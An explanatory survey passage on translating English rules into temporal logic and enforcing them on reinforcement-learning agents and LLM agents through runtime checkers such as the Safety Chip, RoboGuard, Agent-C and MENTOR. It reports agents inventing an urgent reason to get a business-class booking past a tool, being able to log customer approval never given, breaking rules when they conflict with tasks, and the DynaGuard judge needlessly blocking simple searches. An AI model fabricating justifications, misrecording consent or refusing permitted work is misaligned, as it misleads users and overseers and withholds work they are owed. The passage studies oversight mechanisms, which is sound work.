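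An agent could instead learn a single reward function from behaviour and have no explicit rules. In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) give an example where this fails. A care robot should help a person if and only if the person's latest signal gave consent. The standard learner they tested bases rewards only on the current state, which doesn't record earlier signals. In each of 500 trials, it took the wrong action in 30 to 70 per cent of time steps. They designed the example to show this weakness, and storing the latest signal in the state would fix it, but they argue that a designer who knows what to store already more or less knows the norm.

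More recent work also learns from people's stated choices. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) learn the weights in a weighted version of signal temporal logic from comparisons, rankings or demonstrations. Their method keeps a safety guarantee while fitting the preferences, and they tested it on robot navigation and Formula 1 data.

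### Weights and rankings

If rules are weighted, enough small violations can outweigh a serious one. Suppose a robot needs a key card for an errand. It can take one from an empty desk without permission, or interrupt people at 60 desks before someone lends it one. Taking things without permission has a weight of 50, and each interruption has a weight of 1. Without discounting, the 60 interruptions outweigh taking the card.

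| Plan | Cards taken without permission | Interruptions | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the card | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| Ask at every desk | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The weights favour taking the card. The shopping robot uses a strict, or lexicographic, ranking of its rules. If this agent did the same, with the rule about taking things at the top, it would ask instead, even with 60,000 desks.

Neither answer is obviously right for every pair of rules. Many people would refuse to allow an injury in order to prevent interruptions, however many there were, but a ranking seems excessive if it makes the agent ruin everyone's working day to avoid borrowing one card.

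### Restraining bolts

The methods so far need a model of what each action is likely to do, but a reinforcement learning agent can start without one. It tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns which actions tend to bring more reward. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way for an authority to impose LTLf formulas on such an agent, using a "restraining bolt" named after a science-fiction device that keeps robots obedient. The bolt gives the agent extra reward when its behavior satisfies a formula. The formulas can refer to features of the world that the agent doesn't use.

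In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) instead penalised violations, using the violation specifications described earlier. But someone still had to find suitable penalties by trial and error. Neufeld and colleagues (2025) replaced that trial and error with an algorithm that computes the penalties from a ranking of the norms.

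Their agent treats each norm as a separate objective. For every situation s and action a, it learns an estimate Q(s, a) of its future reward from the task, and an estimate Nᵢ(s, a) of the discounted number of times it will go on to violate norm i. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − r₁ N₁(s, a) − r₂ N₂(s, a) − …

where rᵢ is the penalty for violating norm i. The algorithm finds the penalties before training:

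1. It computes the policies that are best for at least one combination of positive penalties.
2. From these, it picks the policy that the ranking prefers. It keeps those with the fewest expected violations of the top norm, then compares them on the next norm, and so on. The task reward comes last.
3. It uses linear programming to find the smallest penalties under which this policy beats all the others by a small margin.

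For example, suppose the key-card errand earns the robot 25 points if it takes the card and 20 if it asks, because asking is slower. With a penalty of 1 per interruption, asking earns 20 − 60 = −40 points if it causes 60 interruptions. The penalty for taking the card must then be more than 65 for the robot to prefer asking. With 600 desks, it would have to be more than 605. The penalties enforce the ranking only in the environment for which the algorithm computed them.

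### What the ranking guarantees

Neufeld and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal under the computed penalties follows the ranking. Such a policy has the lowest possible expected discounted number of violations of the top norm. Among the policies that achieve this, it has the lowest number for the second norm, and so on down the ranking.

The proof assumes that the designer has ranked every norm above or below every other (a total order), although the researchers say the framework can handle some partial orders. It also covers only the optimal policy, which an agent may not reach with limited training. If the norms never conflict, so that some action is always best for all of them at once, the ranking is unnecessary, and a single policy minimises the violations of every norm.

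In the main case study, a merchant must reach a market before sunset and, as a lower priority, avoid dangerous areas. Every route to the market crosses a dangerous area. When given only the rule about danger, the merchant circles near home until time runs out. When given both rules, it crosses the first dangerous area but avoids a second, even though crossing it would lead to more goods.

The computed penalty is 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, even though meeting the deadline is the more important norm. A penalty only has to offset what the agent would gain by breaking the norm, so its size doesn't measure the norm's importance. The merchant already earns rewards for selling goods at the market, so it probably needs a smaller penalty to make it get there on time.

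Another case study tests a duty that applies once the agent has broken a rule. The merchant must avoid danger, but if bandits attack it in a dangerous area, it must hand over its goods. The researchers forced the merchant to move towards the market. It handed over its goods in the dangerous area it couldn't avoid and stayed out of the other dangerous area.

Separate estimates also make the rules easier to change. The agent can suspend a norm by multiplying its term by zero and restore it by multiplying the term by one. The designer may have to repeat step 3 but not the much slower step 1. This allowed the merchant's permission to gather wood to start partway through a run. The method works only for norms whose violations the agent has already learned to predict, so a rule a user has just invented still requires training. The remaining estimates also describe an agent that was obeying the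 suspended norm, so they may be inaccurate once the agent's behaviour changes.

Step 1 takes a lot of time and memory. Finding the penalties for the two norms about the market and danger took about two and a half hours and used up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

### When a strict ranking is too strict

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) point out in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* that if a strict ranking of norms puts avoiding collisions first, a self-driving car's best policy is to stay in the garage. Any journey carries some risk of a collision, and under that ranking no benefit can make up for even a tiny increase in the risk.

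They therefore soften the ranking. Each norm gets a compliance score between 0 and 1, which is 1 if the agent never violates it. They multiply the score by b raised to the power of the norm's rank, and add the results to a score for the task. Suppose two norms have ranks 2 and 1, and two policies do equally well at the task:

| Policy | Top norm | Lower norm | Score with b = 10 | Score with b = 100 |
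|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.60 | 103 | 9,760 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.95 | 105.5 | 9,695 |

With these invented scores, policy B wins when b = 10 because its large improvement on the lower norm outweighs a slight loss on the top one. When b = 100, policy A wins, as it would under a strict ranking.

The researchers train agents with 100 different penalty combinations per set of norms and keep the combination that scores best, rather than deriving the penalties. This lets them use neural networks in environments too large for the 2025 algorithm, but without that algorithm's guarantee.

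The method was tested on the arcade game Pac-Man with two conflicting norms. The more important one required the player to eat a ghost before its score reached 100, and the other forbade eating ghosts at all. With one standard learning method, PPO, the agent broke the first norm in about 4 per cent of games. It ate an average of 1.03 ghosts per game, close to the one it needed, compared with 3.6 without norms. But good penalties don't help much if the agent can't learn what they require. With another method, DQN, the agent broke the first norm in about 41 per cent of games and won only 18 per cent, compared with 84 per cent without norms.

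The search also takes a lot of computation. It involved training five agents for each combination, and each agent's 20 million training steps took about five hours on one processor core. At that rate, 100 combinations would take about 2,500 core-hours.

### What "you must not" leaves out

The vacuum cleaner's rules against interrupting people and injuring them could both begin with "You must not", and a translator would give both the form G ¬x. The researchers gave the first a weight of 5 and the second a weight of 40,000, a difference that isn't in the wording. A stronger word such as "forbidden" gives a hint of a rule's weight, but people use it for minor offenses like illegal parking as well as serious ones like poisoning.

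Other facts about a rule can help settle its priority. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025) discusses eFLINT, a language for writing norms as programs, and notes that conflicting permissions and prohibitions may come from people with different authority, or from sources that differ in precedence or specificity. eFLINT has no explicit way to record such priorities. The dialogue system ranks newer norms above older ones by default, which is simple to apply but uses only the order in which the user spoke.

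A fixed priority can also defeat a rule's purpose. In *Built to Behave*, Tulcan (2026) argues that a set of norms may not cover every situation in which breaking one is justified. His version of the restraining bolt links norms to the human values behind them and permits a violation when those values justify it. For example, people knock to respect the privacy of whoever is inside, but someone calling for help presumably cares more about getting help than about privacy. A designer still has to decide how much each value matters, which the plain-language rule doesn't specify either.

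A robot could ask its user about a specific conflict, such as "Someone is calling for help and nobody has answered my knock. Should I go in?" Some translators already ask users about distinguishing traces in this way. The answer would rule out some of the possible weights. With the weights from the first example, one owner's robot goes straight in and another's waits for an answer, although both owners gave the same two rules and the translator translated both correctly.

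## Can translated rules constrain an agent run by a language model?

The planners described so far choose every action. Many robots and software agents now leave that choice to a large language model, which receives a request, proposes an action, receives the result and proposes another. The model doesn't use a formula to plan, so a planner's guarantees don't apply to it, but a separate program can check each proposed action. A person states the rules in English, a translator turns them into formulas, and the checker allows an action only if the automata built from those formulas permit it.

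### One turn of the loop

Suppose a language model controls the parcel robot, which is in the corridor and hasn't knocked. The automaton for the knocking rule is in the state *not yet knocked*.

1. The model proposes going into the office.
2. The checker predicts which atomic propositions the action would make true. Here the set is {enter}.
3. It tries this set on a copy of the automaton, which moves to *violated*.
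4. It rejects the action, so the robot stays in the corridor and the real automaton doesn't move.
5. It sends the model the English rule and the reason for the rejection, which is that the robot hasn't knocked.
6. The model proposes knocking. The copy moves to *knocked*, so the robot knocks and the real automaton follows.

A good checker also rejects an action that breaks no rule yet but makes a violation unavoidable. Suppose that after visiting the laboratory, the robot must report to the front desk and must stay out of the corridor:

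G (lab → F desk) ∧ G (lab → G ¬corridor)

If the corridor is the only way to the desk, the robot has to break a rule once it enters the laboratory. The checker can't detect this from the automaton alone, because the trace {lab}, {desk} satisfies both formulas. It also needs a map of the building. The Safety Chip, an early checker that Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) describe in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, tests only whether the automaton still has a path to an accepting state, so it would let this robot enter the laboratory.

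### Rules in the prompt and rules in a checker

Yang and colleagues translate each English rule separately with a language model, have LTL experts check the formulas, and join them with "and". They tested the method with GPT-4 on 20 household tasks in a simulator, such as putting salmon in the fridge, with one to five rules per task. One set of rules covered the order in which the agent could visit four rooms. The other also covered objects, as in "You must close the fridge if you have ever opened it". Each prompt included a worked example with the right actions for the task, so the rules were the main difficulty.

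| Where the rules were | Rooms: task completed | Rooms: rules obeyed | Objects: task completed | Objects: rules obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| In the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| In the prompt, reworded by experts | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| In the checker, formulas not verified | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| In the checker, formulas verified | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

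The 100 per cent scores for obedience were almost certain in advance, because the researchers used the automaton to score the runs and the simulator gave the checker exact information about what was true at each moment. The 98 per cent for completed tasks is more informative, because it shows that GPT-4 could usually find another way after a rejection. In the fourth row, mistranslation left some rules unenforced and made the agent fail more tasks.

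The paper's illustration of a translation shows how a formula can block a task. It turns "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" into

(¬is_grabbed(pie)) U is_in(salmon, freezer)

The formula refers to a freezer instead of a fridge. It also uses U ("until") instead of W ("weak until"), so a checker would prevent the agent from finishing until the salmon was in the freezer, even if the agent never touched the pie. The paper's longer example uses W for a rule of the same kind.

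The researchers then gave a four-legged robot two tasks with up to ten rules each. With the rules in the prompt, the agent completed 98 per cent of runs but obeyed the rules in only 34 per cent, and in none with more than five rules. With the checker, it also completed 98 per cent and obeyed the rules in all of them. Two tasks are too few to estimate these rates precisely, but the agent clearly had more trouble as the number of rules grew.

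In three further tests, the rules contradicted the task. The agent with the checker stopped, while the agents without it carried on and broke rules. Stopping works if the task can wait, but if someone inside the office is calling for help and nobody has answered the robot's knock, every option breaks a rule, including standing still. The checker can't rank these violations by severity, because formulas joined with "and" have no weights.

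### Writing formulas for the robot's surroundings

A rule such as "Don't harm people" doesn't mention any place or action that a robot's software recognises. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a system called RoboGuard. A second language model, which doesn't receive the user's messages, applies general rules to the robot's current map of regions, objects and the routes between them. If the map shows a hazardous area, for example, the model can write a formula that forbids going there. RoboGuard then runs the robot's whole plan through the resulting automaton. If the automaton rejects the plan, RoboGuard falls back on the safety formula alone.

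Each check takes one model query and about 4,330 tokens. The robot completed all ten safe test tasks both with and without RoboGuard, so the checks caused no needless failures, though ten tasks are too few to rule out a low failure rate. But no expert can verify a formula that a model writes while the robot is moving. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the enforced plan always satisfies the formula, and trace the remaining failures to missing or wrong formulas. The robot's map also has to be accurate. In one run, RoboGuard wrote no rule about people until the robot had detected a person and added them to its map.

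### Agents that use software tools

A software agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to do things like look up an order or book a flight. Checking its actions against a rule is easier than checking a robot's, because the software already records each call and its arguments.

Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, checks rules about the sequence of an agent's calls. One rule for a shop requires the agent to identify the customer before it opens an order. This resembles the knocking rule, but with only a single proposition *identified*, an identified customer could see someone else's order, so the Agent-C rule also requires that the identification succeeded and that the order belongs to that customer. Before each call, a solver checks whether the calls so far, plus the new one, can still be part of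 a trace that satisfies the rules.

The researchers used simulated customer-service tasks, 115 for a shop and 50 for an airline. Without the checker, the agents had the policy only as English text.

| Agent | Policy followed, no checker | Task completed within policy, no checker | Task completed within policy, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
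| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

With the checker, both agents followed the policy in every task. For the airline, compliance rose by about 30 percentage points but task completion rose by less than five, so stopping a violation seldom turned a failed task into a successful one.

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, try to close this gap by telling the agent what to do next. Their system translates a whole manual into LTL before the agent starts. In the paper's example, the manual requires staff to check the distance before booking a trip, forbids flights under 500 kilometres, and restricts business class. For a route from x to y, the first two rules are

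¬(train(x, y) ∨ flight(x, y)) W checked(x, y)

G (short(x, y) → G ¬flight(x, y))

MENTOR tracks each route separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking to Montreal. A solver checks the arguments of a call, such as the travel class. When MENTOR blocks a call, it quotes the rule from the manual and suggests a permitted call, either a required earlier step that was missed or the same call with corrected arguments.

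In one task, a user asks for a business-class flight without giving the urgent reason that the manual requires. AgentSpec, a checker that blocks calls but suggests no alternative, stopped the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs. In five runs, the agent then booked nothing. MENTOR instead suggests the same flight in economy.

Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs were correct. These are the results for two commercial models in four domains.

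| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

MENTOR helped in every case, but even the best result leaves almost a quarter of the tasks unreliable.

### Delays and needless refusals

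Agent-C increased the average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds with Qwen3-32B, an open model. MENTOR added little time per call, but the agent had to replace blocked calls. With a smaller Qwen3 model in the operations domain, the average number of calls per task rose from 4.3 to 5.3, and the time per task rose from roughly 43 seconds to 51. With Llama 3.1, which often repeated blocked calls, the average rose from 4.8 calls to 8.7, and the time more than doubled, from about three seconds to six. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) report in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* that their checker, ContrAgent, which needs no language model while it checks, takes orders of magnitude less time per call than the alternatives they tested.

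The papers report needless refusals mainly through their effect on completed tasks. DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge whether an action breaks a policy written in English, did badly by this measure. In Kamath and colleagues' shop, it raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 38 to 77 per cent but cut the share of tasks completed within the policy from 26 to 10 per cent. Agent-C raised that share to 53 per cent. In one of Anand and colleagues' airline tasks, DynaGuard repeatedly blocked calls, including simple searches, because it wrongly treated each one as needing the user's confirmation.

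### Duties without a deadline

A checker works by refusing actions, which suits prohibitions. Duties are harder. Suppose an agent must archive a security report at some point after installing a program:

G (install → F archive)

After the installation, the agent can make a hundred other calls without breaking the rule, because it may still archive the report later. Xiao and colleagues therefore treat the duty as pending while the session runs, and as broken only if the session ends before the agent archives the report. Their checker blocks a call only if the call would make the rule impossible to satisfy.

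The Safety Chip and MENTOR get some control by treating the end of a task as an action they can block. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the agent puts a book on a shelf and tries to finish. The checker blocks this because the rules also require the agent to visit the television and put the mail on the office table. The agent does both and tries again. The checker blocks it again because the agent has passed through the hallway, which means it must also visit a statue.

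However, refusing to let an agent stop doesn't make it do its duty. In the four domains in the table, MENTOR lets the agent finish after 25 calls, even with duties still open. A household robot that runs all day may never try to finish, so it may never trigger the check.

When MENTOR has access to a model's token probabilities, it can push harder. It adds 0.5b to the probability of a token that leads towards an open duty and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The number b starts at 1 and grows each time the agent does something else. Suppose the model would choose such a token with probability 0.1 every time. Then MENTOR raises the probability to

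(0.1 + 0.5b) / (1 + 0.5b)

which is 0.4 on the first attempt, 0.55 on the second and 0.64 on the third. It keeps rising but never reaches 1.

A deadline helps if it is measured in calls. If the agent must archive the report within three calls of the installation, then after two other calls the checker can reject everything except archiving. But if the deadline is ten minutes, the agent can break the rule by doing nothing, and the checker can't prevent that because it can only refuse actions.

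### Events the checker doesn't recognise

The checker uses only the labelling function's output. ContrAgent uses fixed tests, such as whether the agent called a certain tool, whether an argument matches a pattern, or how many calls the agent has made. These tests always give the same result for the same input, but a fixed pattern can miss a message with unexpected wording. MENTOR labels such text with a language model, which handles more wordings but can make mistakes.

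Anand and colleagues measured how much the labels matter by keeping the formulas the same and changing only the model that wrote the labels. In the Sneaky Sasquatch domain, an agent running on Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs on 80 per cent of tasks when GPT-4.1 wrote the labels. When five open models with no special training wrote them, the figure was between 2 and 7 per cent. With a small open model trained on GPT-4.1's labels, it was 68 per cent. In the retail domain, the choice of labelling model made little difference.

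It also matters who can make a proposition true. When a booking tool rejected business class and reported that an urgent reason was necessary, agents without a checker often invented one. MENTOR takes the reason from the user's request, so the agent can't supply it. In Agent-C, however, some rules require the customer's approval, which the agent records by calling a special tool. The checker can confirm that the agent called the tool but not that the customer approved, so the agent could record an approval the customer never gave.

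Some violations can be detected only after the action. If an agent must not open medical files, but has to open a file to learn whether it is medical, the checker will detect the violation too late to prevent it. MENTOR also checks only tool calls, so it can't enforce a rule against promising refunds in conversation.

### Could a capable model just follow the English?

The case against a separate checker is that a good enough model won't need one. GPT-4 obeyed the rules in its prompt in 56 per cent of Yang and colleagues' runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the shop's policy in 93 per cent of tasks two years later. The tasks differ, so the figures don't measure progress exactly. In a set of banking tasks, MENTOR raised Llama 3.1's success rate from 0 to 76 per cent but raised the stronger Qwen3.6's only from 82 to 90, so better models may have less to gain. None of these three studies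 ran agents on Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate translators in Schön and colleagues' tests.

A model given the rules in English can also use common sense. For example, it might treat "Never go into the laboratory" as not applying during a fire.

A language model has to interpret the rule afresh at every step. If it obeys a rule 99 per cent of the time and the rule matters on 100 occasions, it has only about a 37 per cent chance of never breaking it. A checker with a wrong formula makes the same mistake every time until someone finds it, but one correction then fixes every later run. This is the strongest argument for the checker, though it depends on someone finding the mistake.

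Yang and colleagues leave inspecting the translation to experts. Quartey and colleagues' system, LIMP, uses fixed rules to turn the steps of its automaton back into English, so a user can correct the translation without reading LTL. But people in Siu and colleagues' study tended to accept specifications that allowed too much. MENTOR uses language models for this step. One model writes the formulas, and another writes test traces and marks each as acceptable or not. If the two disagree, the formulas or the marks go back for review. Both models can still misread the manual in the same way.

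How much a checker adds also depends on the rule. A checker works well for "Identify the customer before opening an order" because the software records both events. To check "Don't interrupt people", something has to decide whether a person who pauses has finished speaking. If a language model makes that decision, the checker can only be as reliable as the model's judgement.
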